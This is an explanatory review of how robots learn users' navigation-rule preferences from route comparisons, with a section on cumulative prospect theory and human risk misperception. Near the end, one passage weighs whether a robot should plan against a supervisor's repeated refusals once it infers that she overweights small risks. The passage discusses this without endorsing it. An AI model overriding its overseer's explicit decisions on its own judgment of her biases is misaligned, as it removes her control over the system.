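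The ten repeat users offer the closest thing to a test, because they had some experience of the system before they drew their rules. Their initial travel times varied less than the novices' did, and revising the rules changed those times less. Among them, the link between having many rules and accepting many alternatives disappeared. These results fit the idea that people learn how much travel time rules add by using the system. However, the repeat users accepted alternatives almost as often as the novices. If people waived their rules mainly because the added time surprised them, the repeat users should have waived theirs much less often. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, and they were not randomly assigned to the experienced group, so they may have differed from the novices in other ways.

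### A stricter reading than the users intended

Part of the gap between the rules people wrote and the routes they chose has a simpler explanation. Nobody in the study had said the rules were absolute. The instructions described them as guidance and said that roads encourage the robot to drive in one direction. But the program started by treating every penalty as prohibitive and every road as about as attractive as the mathematics allows. If the segments on the map are all equally long, driving along a road counts almost nothing against a route at that setting, so the robot will go far out of its way to reach one.

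A participant might draw a road as a mild suggestion. The first route she sees takes a long detour to follow it, so she picks the direct route instead. The study counts this as accepting an alternative, and the average travel time falls. But she has only corrected the program's extreme interpretation of her drawing, without changing her mind or discovering that her rule causes delays. The 1.81 therefore measures how much the program's interpretation of the rules slowed travel, which matches the delay from what people wanted only if they wanted their rules followed to the letter.

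This matters for the comparison between stated preferences and observed choices, because the two conflict only where the person meant the statement strictly. A supervisor who closes an area and later approves a crossing has contradicted herself if she meant the closure strictly. If she meant it as a general preference, she has just filled in a detail she was never asked for. The drawing tool offered no way to tell these two meanings apart. A checkbox for rules that must always hold would have shown how many of the 21 rules people considered negotiable when they drew them.

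### Choosing between two bad routes

Some participants complained that both routes contained behaviour they did not want, so they had to pick "the lesser of two evils". Such a choice still shows that they preferred one route to the other, but it is poor evidence that they found that route acceptable. The study nevertheless counts the chosen route as an accepted alternative.

Refusals can mislead in a similar way. Some participants said they had rejected a route because it broke both a major rule and a minor one, and would have accepted it if it had broken only the minor one. From the refusal, the program learns only that the two rules' combined weight exceeds the time saved. It needs another question to learn that the major rule carries nearly all of that weight, and it may not ask that question within its limit of 20.

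The researchers collected data that could help here. In every round they asked participants how acceptable each of the two routes was, and in every third round they also asked why participants had made their choice. The published results do not include the acceptability ratings. If participants mostly rated the accepted alternatives well, the complaint would apply only to a few awkward pairs of routes; otherwise, the revised weights would largely describe what people put up with when nothing better was on offer.

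Almost half the participants wanted to change their rules during the comparisons. This is good evidence that seeing the routes had taught them something, and to that extent it supports Wilde and colleagues. It also suggests that participants often wanted a change other than waiving a rule. The program could make a rule matter less, but it could not move a boundary, reverse a road's direction or add a missing rule. Someone who sees that her closed area blocks a useful passage along the wall may want to shrink the area by two metres. If she can only approve a route along the wall, the program will infer that she cares less about the whole area, and may later send the robot through the middle of it.

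Wilde suggests in his thesis that the software might show people how the robot would behave as they draw their rules, or let them edit the rules during the comparisons. Blidaru and colleagues had already proposed displaying the delay a set of rules causes as it grows. Either change would give users most of the information that the researchers think they lacked, and either could be used to create the comparison group missing from the study. One group would see the delays and redraw its rules, while another would answer questions about pairs of routes. If people waive rules because they hadn't known about the delays, the two groups should end up with similar travel times. If the second group ends up with much faster robots, the likelier cause would be something about choosing between ready-made routes, such as the prominence of the time saving.

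The order of the pairs could also be tested. The program started with the largest savings it found among its five candidates, so participants saw the strongest case for breaking a rule before any weak ones. That may have taught them early on that the exercise was about waiving rules, or it may equally have made the later savings look too small to bother with. Because the program used the same policy with everyone, the results can't show whether the order mattered, or how.

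The group's later work partly addresses the complaint about bad pairs of routes. The University of Waterloo describes an extension in which users correct the robot's current route themselves instead of having to choose between the two routes on the screen.

### No one was in danger

The participants worked only with a map. No pedestrians walked through the slow zones, nobody would have answered for an accident, and the participants had read that the robot avoids obstacles whatever the traffic rules. It was therefore reasonable to let the robot through a busy area to save time, and doing so implies little about what the same people would allow in a building full of colleagues. The time savings were also hypothetical, since no production line was waiting for the parts. It is hard to say whether the lack of real danger or the lack of real savings distorted the choices more, though only the savings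 appeared on the screen as a number.

In the last phase of the session, participants drove the simulated robot themselves from a given start to a given goal, and could follow or break their own rules. This phase could have shown what people do without two prepared routes to choose from or a menu showing the seconds saved. If someone had waived a slow zone on the screen but then slowed down for it while driving, that would have been a reason to doubt the waiver. Neither the article by Wilde and colleagues nor Wilde's thesis reports which routes the participants drove or how many of their own rules they broke. The results they do report from after the drive come from questionnaires, in which participants still rated their rules between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 on average and gave the software a mean score of 69 out of 100 on a standard usability scale.

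## Users who contradict themselves or change with circumstances

Four of the 31 participants in the Waterloo user study gave answers that no fixed set of weights could explain. Suppose one of them let the robot cross a closed area to save 16 seconds on its way to the loading dock, but refused to let it cross the same area to save 20 seconds on its way to storage. If each crossing counts as one violation, her approval means the area's weight is at most 16, and her refusal means it is at least 20. No weight satisfies both, so the feasible space is empty.

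Wilde and colleagues could detect such conflicts only because the study covered several deliveries. With a single delivery, the questions end once all the remaining weights lead to the same route, so the program never reaches a contradiction. Even with several deliveries, many errors go unnoticed. A participant whose weight is 10 might click on the wrong route and turn down a saving of 16 seconds. The program then sets her minimum weight at 16, which is wrong but conflicts with nothing until another question exposes the error. Because participants had drawn about as many rules as they gave answers, some set of weights could often fit all the answers, including a mistaken one. At least four participants therefore gave answers that departed from the cost formula, and there may have been more.

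Some of the four may not have made a mistake. Their answers conflict only if the penalty for a violation adds up segment by segment, as the formula assumes. A supervisor who objects equally to any entry into a closed area, however far the robot drives inside, can give answers that contradict the formula while following one simple policy. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) raises the same concern about simulated users, whose preferences are linear by design. It therefore also tests its method on people, who teach a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and teach a small social robot how to gesture.

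Whatever the cause, the program in the user study could not handle an empty feasible space. Its last step was to pick the highest weights that fitted all of a participant's answers, and no weights did so for these four participants. Wilde and colleagues do not explain which weights it used instead.

### Probabilities in place of permanent cuts

The 2019 version of the method, which Wilde and colleagues tested only in simulation, allows for wrong answers. It assumes that each answer agrees with the user's true weights with probability p, which they call the user's accuracy. Accuracy must be above one half, since at one half the answers would be random.

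The program no longer discards weights. It assigns a probability to each equivalence region, the set of weights that share a best route, and so in effect to each route that might be her favourite. When she prefers route A to route B, the program multiplies the probability of every region by one of three numbers:

- p, if A costs less than B for all the weights in the region;
- 1 − p, if B costs less for all of them;
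- ½, if A costs less for some weights in the region and B for others.

It then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

The two-rule map of Wilde, Kulić and Smith illustrates this. The example here omits the route that crosses only area 2, to keep the arithmetic short. Three candidates remain: the route through both areas, with cost 4 + w1 + w2; the route that crosses only area 1, with cost 6 + w1; and the rule-abiding route, with cost 8. All three are assumed to be equally likely at the start, and p is 0.8.

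The user first prefers the route through both areas to the rule-abiding one. Her answer fits every weight that makes the route through both areas the best, so that route's probability is multiplied by 0.8. It fits none of the weights that make the rule-abiding route the best, so that route's probability is multiplied by 0.2. Her answer fits only some of the weights that make crossing only area 1 the best, so that route's probability is multiplied by ½. With weights of 0 and 3, for example, the route through both areas costs 7 and beats the rule-abiding route, but with weights of 0 and 6 it costs 10 and loses.

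She then prefers crossing only area 1 to crossing both areas. Now the route through area 1 gets 0.8 and the route through both areas gets 0.2, while the rule-abiding route gets 0.5.

| Candidate for the best route | At the start | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through both areas | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Through area 1 only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Around both areas | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

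In the 2018 model, the same two answers left no doubt about which route was best. In this model they leave a 39 percent chance that another route is best, but the program can now recover from a mistaken answer. Suppose she clicks on the wrong route in the second question. The 2018 program would permanently rule out the route she really wants, while this one lowers its probability to 0.12 and raises that of the route through both areas to 0.76. If the program repeats the question and she answers correctly, the probability of her route rises to 0.31 and that of the other falls to 0.50. After another correct answer, her route is again the most probable, at 0.56 compared with 0.22.

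The probability of the rule-abiding route also rises during this exchange, from 0.12 to 0.22, although none of the three answers concerned it. The factor of ½ causes this. One answer for a route and one against it multiply its probability by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the probability of any route the question doesn't bear on is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her indecision between two shortcuts is hardly evidence that she wants no shortcut, but the side effect is useful because it keeps raising the probability of neglected routes until the program asks about them. Wilde and colleagues rely on it in their proof that the method works.

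### How much error the method can absorb

According to that proof, the probability that the program has found the user's best route converges to 1 as the questions continue. The core of the argument is a single question asked over and over. If she has answered n times, k of them correctly, and the program estimates her accuracy at q, the probability it gives to the right route is

1 / (1 + (q / (1 − q))^(n − 2k))

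With q = 0.8, each correct answer multiplies the odds of the right route by 4 and each wrong one divides them by 4. After seven correct answers and three wrong ones, the odds are 256 to 1. If a user is right more than half the time, the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones will eventually exceed any given number, so the odds grow without limit. This is true even if the estimate q is inaccurate, as long as it is also above one half.

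The proof doesn't establish how many questions this takes. It also requires her accuracy to exceed one half for every pair of routes, which is a much stronger condition than being right most of the time overall. If she consistently misjudges one crossing, that condition fails, and repeating the question won't correct the error.

Wilde and colleagues measured the speed in simulations. They recruited people to draw rules on the layout of a real industrial facility, producing sets of 26, 41 and 52 constraints, and then generated the answers by computer. They compared the new method with volume removal, a 2017 method by Sadigh and colleagues that chooses the question likely to rule out the largest share of possible weights. The new method chooses the question likely to remove the most probability from equivalence regions. The questions they choose can differ greatly because the regions vary so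 much in size. One answer may rule out a huge block of weights that all lead to the same route and leave nearly as many candidate routes as before.

Over 180 trials in which simulated users answered about 90 percent of the questions correctly, the new method found the best route within 30 questions in 70 percent of trials, and volume removal did so in 40 percent. When the users gave wrong answers at a constant rate of 20 percent, the figures were 42 and 20 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the score is the probability assigned to the right region, which the new method is designed to raise. But a supervisor would presumably care more about getting the right route than about the exact weights behind it.

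An error of 0.1 in the program's estimate of the user's accuracy made little difference, but the accuracy itself mattered a lot. With 52 constraints and a user who was right 70 percent of the time, the program made little progress in 20 questions. Even at 90 percent accuracy, the median trial needed 17 questions before the program gave the best route a probability above one half. Participants in the user study answered at most 20 questions, spread over many deliveries. Wilde and colleagues justify using the error-free model in that study by saying that it learns quickly and that a probabilistic model would usually need more answers.

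### Asking about the costliest mistake

Learning with equivalence regions is slow on some maps, because each question changes the probability of only a few regions. Counting regions also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. A route that is one percent worse for the user than her favourite counts the same as one that is twice as bad.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by the size of the possible mistake. The regret of a route under a given set of weights is its cost divided by the cost of the best route, both calculated with those weights, so the best route has a regret of 1. For each pair of possible sets of weights, the program finds the best route under each set and adds together each route's regret under the other set. It multiplies this sum by the probabilities of both sets and shows the user the pair of routes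 with the highest result.

On the two-rule map, suppose the program considers three guesses at the weights of the two areas: (0, 0), (0, 3) and (8, 8). The best routes for these guesses are, in order, through both areas, through area 1 only, and around both. For a user with weights of (8, 8), driving through both areas has a total of 20, while her best route has a total of 8, so the regret is 20/8, or 2.5. For a user with weights of (0, 0), going around both has a total of 8, while her best route has a total of 4, so the regret is 8/4, or 2. The sum of 4.5 is higher than for any other pair, so the program starts with these two routes. If the user prefers the route through both areas, (8, 8) becomes unlikely. At an accuracy of 0.8, the three guesses now have probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, and the pair with the highest result differs only in whether the robot crosses area 2. These are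 the same two questions as in the worked example, but here the calculation determines their order.

The researchers tested the regret method on two simulated driving tasks and on a mobile robot in a building with 18 areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable. The competing method, published by Biyik and colleagues in 2019, picks the questions that should reveal the most about the weights. For the mobile robot, the regret method found the best route in nearly all trials after five questions, while the competing method still had an average error of about 15 percent after eight. Both methods were equally bad at estimating the weights, so the robot could do what the user wanted without knowing accurately how much she cared about each area. The program chose among only 5 to 32 routes for each delivery, which makes the five-question result less impressive.

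A route chosen this way may also be a poor guide to the next delivery. In the basic driving task, an estimate that produced a good route in one situation generally did so in others, with a correlation of 0.92 between the error in the first situation and the error in the others. For the mobile robot, there was no correlation. Driving features such as speed and distance to another car matter everywhere, but a penalty for a marked area matters only on trips that pass near it. An answer about one delivery could therefore help the program in the user study with other deliveries only where they had rules in common.

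### Error rates that depend on the difference in cost

Regret queries should also be easier to answer, because the two routes differ more in cost. In the basic driving task, simulated users picked the lower-cost route with an average probability of 94 percent under the regret method and 84 percent under the other method. But the simulation assumes that errors become rarer as the difference in cost grows, so the result confirms only that the routes differed more. The researchers had not tried these questions on people.

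That assumption comes from the noisily rational model. The simplest form of the 2019 model instead has a constant error rate. The table compares a constant accuracy of 0.8 with the noisily rational formula at θ = 0.2, the value used earlier for costs in seconds.

| Difference in cost to the user | Correct answers at a constant rate | Correct answers under the noisily rational model |
|---|---|---|
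| 1 second | 80% | 55% |
| 5 seconds | 80% | 73% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 88% |
| 20 seconds | 80% | 98% |

A constant error rate fits slips of the mouse and lapses of attention, which can happen on easy questions as well as hard ones. An error rate that falls as the routes differ more fits a user who compares them carefully but cannot tell close alternatives apart. Real users presumably make both kinds of error. If the falling rate is correct, a program that assumes a constant one gives too much weight to answers about near ties and too little to answers about clear choices. Wilde and colleagues concede that their model may underuse accurate answers in this way.

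In the formula, the error rate falls as the difference in cost between the routes grows, however large the costs themselves are. A crossing that saves 60 seconds by breaking a rule worth 58 has a difference of only 2 seconds, so the formula predicts as many errors there as for a crossing that saves 6 seconds by breaking a rule worth 4. A supervisor might think longer about the more serious rule and err less. Or she might find the larger amounts harder to compare, in which case the relative difference would be the better guide. The 2019 paper criticises earlier work for using absolute differences, partly because the error rate then changes with the scale of the costs. In that paper, volume removal could be run only after the scale was set by hand for each scenario.

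The choice between the two assumptions has mattered less in simulation than one might expect. The regret program learned quickly even though it used a constant accuracy of 0.85 and its simulated users followed the falling rate. However, under both assumptions a user's departures from her weights are random, and both can fail badly when the departures follow a pattern.

### A different answer on Fridays

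Wilde and colleagues note that a warehouse operator may want different things on different weekdays, or may want the robot to stay out of some area for a while. Their cost formula doesn't include the day of the week, so such an operator "would appear erratic to the learner". They count the probabilistic model's ability to handle such answers as an advantage. The model keeps the program from breaking down, but it treats the changes in her answers as noise even though she has reasons for them.

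Suppose a supervisor has closed an area where a maintenance crew works on Fridays. She would accept a delay of up to 5 seconds to keep the robot out from Monday to Thursday, and up to 30 seconds on Fridays. The program asks her once a day about a crossing that saves 16 seconds. She approves it from Monday to Thursday and refuses it on Friday, and all five answers match her preferences.

If the program compares a weight of 5 with a weight of 30 and assumes a constant accuracy of 0.8, the four approvals and one refusal favor 5 by 64 to 1. The program then assigns 98 percent probability to 5 and plans to cross the area on Fridays too. Under the noisily rational model with θ = 0.2, the odds are about 6,400 to 1, because each approval is very unlikely from someone with a weight of 30. More weeks of the same answers would increase the odds under either model. The robot would still avoid obstacles,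 which no answer can change, but the crew would lose the supervisor's added protection on Fridays, the only day they need it.

The convergence proof doesn't apply here because it assumes one true set of weights, and she has two. A program that recorded the day could learn a separate weight for each day, but it would have to ask up to five times as many questions. The day may also be the wrong thing to record. If the crew sometimes comes on a Wednesday, the program would need to record whether anyone is in the area.

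*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot whose weights change with its surroundings. One module converts the current context and stored rules into numerical preferences, and a pretrained navigation program adjusts the robot's movement to them in real time. The researchers tested it in a user study and on real robots in various indoor environments. Such a robot could treat the Friday closure as a conditional rule. Somebody would still have to state the condition, or the robot would have to recognise it, because choices between routes don't reveal it.

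### Lasting preferences and passing moods

Users' choices sometimes change for reasons that aren't visible on the factory floor. A supervisor with a lorry waiting outside may approve every shortcut that afternoon and return to her usual caution the next day. In *Dancing Between The Lines*, a Princeton senior thesis, Raval (2026) tries to separate a person's persistent preferences from effects that last only one session of work with a robot.

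The thesis uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates preferences at several levels. It treats a person's preferences in one context as a variation on her general preferences, and those as a variation on the preferences of people in her group. The program can then start from an informed guess in a new context. The model also represents the temporary state of the session. If the supervisor's approvals all come on one afternoon, the program can attribute them partly to that afternoon and change its estimate of her lasting weights less.

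Raval tested the model in two simulated environments and in a case study with 16 people. When preferences varied between contexts, it outperformed both a model without the levels and one that ignored context. It also began with an advantage on new recipes. The case study supports a more modest claim, that limited interaction with real people yields interpretable estimates that are coherent within groups. It is harder to establish whether the model correctly sorts a given person's choices into lasting and temporary ones, because nobody can observe the right answer.

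The model also needs data from several sessions, because a single afternoon of approvals could equally come from a user who gives the safety constraint a low weight or from one who is briefly in a hurry. Each participant in the Waterloo study came for only one session, so the study's revised rules could reflect either. Repeating a few questions on another day would have helped, since a slip would seldom recur, a passing mood would probably have gone, and a settled preference should produce the same answer. The study's program looked for a new route in every round, so it was not designed to repeat questions in this way.

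Raval's thesis extends the framework in *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025). That framework adapts to a user only within plans that are already safe, so mistaking a mood for a preference can lead to a plan that annoys the user, but the plan should still be safe.

### The same person on another task

Preferences can also differ from task to task without changing over time. In *Automatic Estimation and Evaluation of Multi-Objective Human Preferences for Learning from Demonstration*, Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had people show a robot arm how to do household jobs such as putting a dish into a dishwasher. Participants then explored different ways for the robot to perform the movement, each a different compromise between objectives, until the robot had an estimate of their preferences. They then demonstrated another job, such as closing the dishwasher,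 and the robot tried to reuse the preferences from the previous job. The main study had 20 participants and followed a small first study.

The smoothness people preferred differed significantly between tasks, and different people wanted different things on the same task, though there were some common tendencies, such as a general liking for smooth motion. The tasks were short, and participants were judging how an arm moved, with no safety rule to waive and no delivery to speed up. The study therefore cannot show how much the weight a supervisor gives to a closed area varies between deliveries. The Waterloo program automatically applied one delivery's answers to another, and these results give a reason to check before doing so.

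Knowing who the user is may not greatly reduce the number of questions they need to be asked either. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) reports a web experiment in which 930 people judged five aspects of an industrial robot's motion, including its speed and direction of approach. Education and affinity for technology did not influence the preferred direction of approach, and the experiment did not confirm an earlier finding that gender and prior experience affect this preference. Neither gender nor education affected how large a range of movement people preferred.

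Hertel and colleagues also found that people wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved it themselves when demonstrating. This makes it harder to use people's behaviour to check their choices. If a Waterloo participant slowed down when driving the robot by hand through a zone where she had let it speed, she might have regretted the waiver, or she might have wanted the robot to drive differently from the way she drives it.

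## Drivers at a yellow light and the misjudgment of risk

A supervisor who overestimates the danger in a closed area will keep refusing the same shortcut, so asking her again won't expose the error. Kwon and colleagues looked for this kind of consistent error in drivers. They recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to imagine returning a rental car when the light ahead turns yellow. Accelerating risks running a red light and getting a $500 ticket, while stopping means returning the car late and owing a late fine.

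The chance of a red light was either 5 or 95 percent. Some questions stated this chance directly. Others described what had happened to earlier drivers, such as the light turning red for 19 of the 380 cars that accelerated. A third version said only that the light would turn red "with some probability". Participants answered first with an eight-second limit and then with no limit, so any effect of time pressure can't be separated from the effect of practice.

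In every condition, most participants stopped. Stopping had the better expected outcome when the chance of a ticket was 95 percent, but the worse one when it was 5 percent. At 5 percent, the expected cost of the $500 ticket is $25, so accelerating is cheaper on average if the late fine is higher than that. When the researchers made one option much better than the other, participants chose it in 93 percent of trials, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

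However, some of the stopping at 5 percent is easy to justify. Participants who read only "with some probability" had no way of knowing that the chance was low. The calculation also counts only the two fines. In their introduction, Kwon and colleagues describe a driver who has a 95 percent chance of making the light, and say that she should still slow down because missing it could mean a ticket or even a collision. Those are the same odds as in the low-risk questions, where the calculation favors going. Participants had seen a picture of the junction with another car waiting to turn across their path, and anyone who thought about hitting it had a reason to stop that the calculation left out.

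### How a 5 percent chance comes to weigh 11 percent

Kwon and colleagues explain the caution with cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. An ordinary expected value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Cumulative prospect theory uses the same calculation, but first adjusts the outcomes and probabilities to match how people seem to perceive them.

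It starts by measuring outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. At the yellow light, this could be a trip with no ticket and no late fine, which makes both fines losses. A value function then converts each gain or loss x into a perceived value:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

The exponents α and β are usually below one, so each additional dollar matters less than the one before. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) gives the example that gaining a first million euros feels better than gaining a second, and notes that ordinary expected utility theory can capture this too. With Tversky and Kahneman's value of 0.88, a $500 loss feels about 9 times as bad as a $40 loss, although it is 12.5 times as large.

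Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losses more than one enjoys gains of the same size, and λ measures its strength. Tversky and Kahneman put λ at 2.25, which makes losing $10 about as bad as winning $25 is good. If both fines count as losses, loss aversion cannot explain why drivers stop at the yellow light, because λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and does not change which is larger.

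The explanation has to come from the last step, probability weighting. For losses, the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

Tversky and Kahneman's δ for losses is 0.69. For a 5 percent chance, 0.05^0.69 is about 0.127 and 0.95^0.69 is about 0.965. Their sum, 1.092, becomes 1.136 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.127 by 1.136 gives 0.11, so the driver treats a 5 percent chance of a ticket as if it were about 11 percent. The same formula gives these weights for other probabilities.

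| Actual chance of the loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 95% | 85% |

When an action has several possible losses, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of losing at least $500, and weights each loss by the difference between successive results, which is why the theory is called cumulative. Kwon and colleagues also rescale the weights of each action's outcomes to sum to one. If making the light counts as a gain of zero, rescaling raises the 11 percent to about 12, because Tversky and Kahneman's parameter for gains gives the 95 percent chance of making it a weight of only about 79 percent.

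Before that rescaling, a driver with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters would pay up to about $41 to avoid a 5 percent chance of a $500 ticket. If the late fine is $35, she stops, even though accelerating would cost her only $25 on average. If the chance of a ticket is 95 percent, its expected cost is $475, but she would pay only about $416 to avoid it, so with a late fine of $450 she would run the light when she ought to stop. The theory therefore describes people who are too cautious about unlikely losses and not cautious enough about likely ones.

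The noisily rational formula uses these perceived values instead of the true expected rewards. The model can then predict that most people will choose the worse option, which the ordinary version cannot do.

### What the model comparison measures

Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the shares of participants who stopped and accelerated. They compared the predicted and actual shares using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction, and reported its logarithm, so lower numbers are better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. If these are natural logarithms, the risk-aware model's typical divergence was about one-eleventh of the other model's. The two models did about equally well at 95 percent, so the advantage came from the low-risk questions. On those questions, the fitted risk-aware model implies that drivers overestimated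 both the chance of a red light and how bad it would be to run it.

The comparison favours the more flexible model. The noisily rational model has one adjustable number, and the risk-aware model adds five more. With two options, each condition gives only a single share to predict, and six adjustable numbers can match almost any share. Kwon and colleagues also fitted both models to invented drivers who accelerated when the light nearly always turned red, and again only the risk-aware model could reproduce the worse choice. This flexibility is useful for a self-driving car that has to predict what other drivers will do. But because the model can fit both timid and reckless drivers, its good fit is little evidence that overweighted probabilities caused the behaviour. The researchers also warn that the model could overfit when a robot has little data.

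A small experiment in the paper's appendix tests the models more fairly by fitting them to one game and checking them on another. Seventeen people had two minutes per game to move through mazes with rewards on the squares. They knew there was a 5 percent chance that a second set of rewards applied. The risk-aware model predicted their moves in the second game better overall. Twelve of the 17 passed up a certain reward of 2 for a 5 percent chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen took a safe reward of about 0.9 instead of a larger one of 1.6 that came with a 5 percent chance of losing 10. Overweighting the 5 percent chance explains both the gamble and the caution, and Tversky and Kahneman's original parameters also predict both choices.

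### Twenty points for certain or 105 with luck

In another pair of studies, people stacked five cups into a tower with the help of a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one took less work and earned 105 points, but only if it stood, and it collapsed 80 percent of the time.

Fifty people answered online after seeing the points and watching five videos of each kind of tower. All the stable towers stood, and only one of the unstable ones did. Most people preferred the stable tower. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the research gives the share as 84 percent in preliminary studies. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the noisily rational model −1.3, where lower is better. If the split was 84 to 16, a coin flip would score about −1.4, so the noisily rational model did no better than guessing.

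Ten people, six of whom had worked with this robot before, then built towers in the laboratory. After ten practice rounds, each person did one round with a robot using the noisily rational model and one with a robot using the risk-aware model. Participants built the stable tower 75 percent of the time. The noisily rational robot predicted they would build the other tower and often reached for a cup its partner wanted, so it had to replan. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance, which the researchers treat as a sign of safety. Participants also found the risk-aware robot more efficient, but their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

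These results show that predicting a partner's choice more accurately makes teamwork smoother, but they are weaker evidence that people misjudge risk. The unstable tower is worth 21 points on average and the stable one 20, but the stable tower becomes the better choice if the unstable one's chance of standing drops below 19 percent. Someone who has seen one success in five videos has no good reason to estimate that chance at 20 percent rather than 18. Even if people did know the exact odds, choosing the stable tower lowered their expected score by only one point.

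Overweighting a small probability would also have pushed people towards the unstable tower, because the unlikely outcome here is the good one. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, a 20 percent chance of 105 points is worth about as much as a certain 23 points, which implies that most people would gamble. The risk-aware model can still fit their caution by making each additional point count for much less than in the original theory. The same theory therefore explains caution at the yellow light mainly by a distorted probability and caution with the cups by a flattened reward. The good fit in each case does not confirm that people actually distorted the probability or valued additional points less.

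The statistical tests do not settle this either. The online cup study had 50 participants, but its test has 29 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to the 30 parameter samples the researchers drew when fitting their models. The test appears to compare runs of the fitting procedure. If so, its tiny p-value doesn't indicate how well the models would predict the behavior of 50 new people. The drivers also didn't risk a real ticket, because they were answering a survey about an imaginary rental car, just as the Waterloo participants were judging routes on a map.

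### One refusal, two explanations

A refusal is hard for a program that learns from choices to interpret, because it may come from strong concern about the outcome or from overweighting a small probability. Suppose a supervisor has closed an area, and a robot crossing it has a 5 percent chance of making somebody step aside. Nobody will be hit, because the robot avoids obstacles whatever she answers. Her choices show that she would accept a delay of up to 20 seconds to keep the robot out.

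Let H be the delay in seconds that she would consider as bad as making someone step aside. If she takes the 5 percent at face value, 0.05 × H is 20 and H is 400. If she weighs it as 11 percent, H is about 180. Her answers depend only on the product of the weight and H, so asking her about a hundred more shortcuts through the same area, each with a different time saving, would only make the estimate of 20 seconds more precise.

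*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of choice "identifiable" if an unlimited and exhaustive set of choices would reveal a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Questions about a single crossing are not exhaustive in this sense. The two explanations give different predictions once the probability changes, as shown in the table, which keeps the value of outcomes linear for simplicity.

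| Chance that someone has to step aside | Longest delay she accepts if she takes the chance at face value | Longest delay she accepts if she overweights small chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 5% | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 50% | 200 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Certain | 400 seconds | 180 seconds |

A program that wrongly takes her at face value will take too many risks in quiet places and too few in busy ones. If the chance is 1 percent, it will cross to save 5 seconds when she would refuse. If the chance is 50 percent, it will detour for up to 200 seconds to spare people an inconvenience, when she thinks avoiding it is worth only 81 seconds.

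The table also suggests which questions the program should ask. She would accept a shortcut that saves 300 seconds but is certain to make someone step aside only if she overweights small chances. She would accept one that saves 5 seconds and has a 1 percent chance of making someone step aside only if she doesn't overweight them. The program should repeat each question, since either answer could be a mistake. It would also have to vary how bad the outcome is, because in the full theory the perceived value of a loss is also nonlinear, and if the questions cover only one kind of harm, the program could mistake that nonlinearity for a high or low H.

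*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) uses this idea to design questions. The learner sets the probabilities of the outcomes so that people with different attitudes to risk would choose differently. The method assumes that the person's true attitude is on a finite list of possible ones. Laidlaw (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, proves that a person's trade-off is easier to learn from yes-or-no decisions when those decisions involve more uncertainty. This can hold even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

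The Waterloo method cannot include such questions, because its screen showed no probabilities. A supervisor there may simply overestimate how often people use the closed area, rather than distort a probability she knows. Showing her a record of how often the area is occupied would help separate these cases. If she then starts to approve the shortcut, she probably had the wrong number in mind. If she keeps refusing, she either overweights the right number or cares a great deal about the people in the area, and the program needs to ask the questions above to tell which.

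### Whether to correct for it

Suppose the program does establish that she overweights small chances and that H is 180. It could then plan with the true probability of 5 percent, and would avoid the crossing only if the detour adds less than 9 seconds. The robot would start taking a shortcut that saves 15 seconds, even though she has refused it every time.

Kwon and colleagues call choices like hers suboptimal, but they use their model only to predict what people will do, so they don't have to decide whether a robot should overrule such a choice. The argument for correcting it is that she presumably wants her rules to serve their purpose, and she might agree to the shortcut if she understood how her judgment was skewed. But people who buy insurance also pay more than their expected loss to remove a small risk, and few would call that a mistake for a machine to correct. When a rule may protect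 others, the case for following the refusals she has given seems stronger. The program can use what it knows about how she perceives risk to predict her answers at crossings it has not asked about.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the confusion between values and risk perception by simulating a robot moving among pedestrians. Each possible action led to a range of outcomes, which the researchers estimated by simulating the action 50 times and recording measures such as progress, clearance and collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. One learning program assumed that these users took probabilities at face value, while another estimated how they distorted probabilities as well as what they preferred.

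When the users followed Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the first program kept choosing worse actions than the second, even as the number of comparisons grew. Tung and colleagues suggest that it accounted for the users' attitude to risk by distorting its estimate of what they valued. When the users took probabilities at face value, the first program learned better, because the second program's additional parameters only slowed its learning. A designer therefore needs evidence about real users before choosing between the two. This experiment cannot provide it, because the risk-sensitive users chose according to the same theory that the second program assumed, and Tung and colleagues leave tests on people to future work.

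In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025), a program instead infers its partner's attitude to risk while they cooperate. It coordinated better with its partners than a program that assumed they were rational, but these partners were also simulated.

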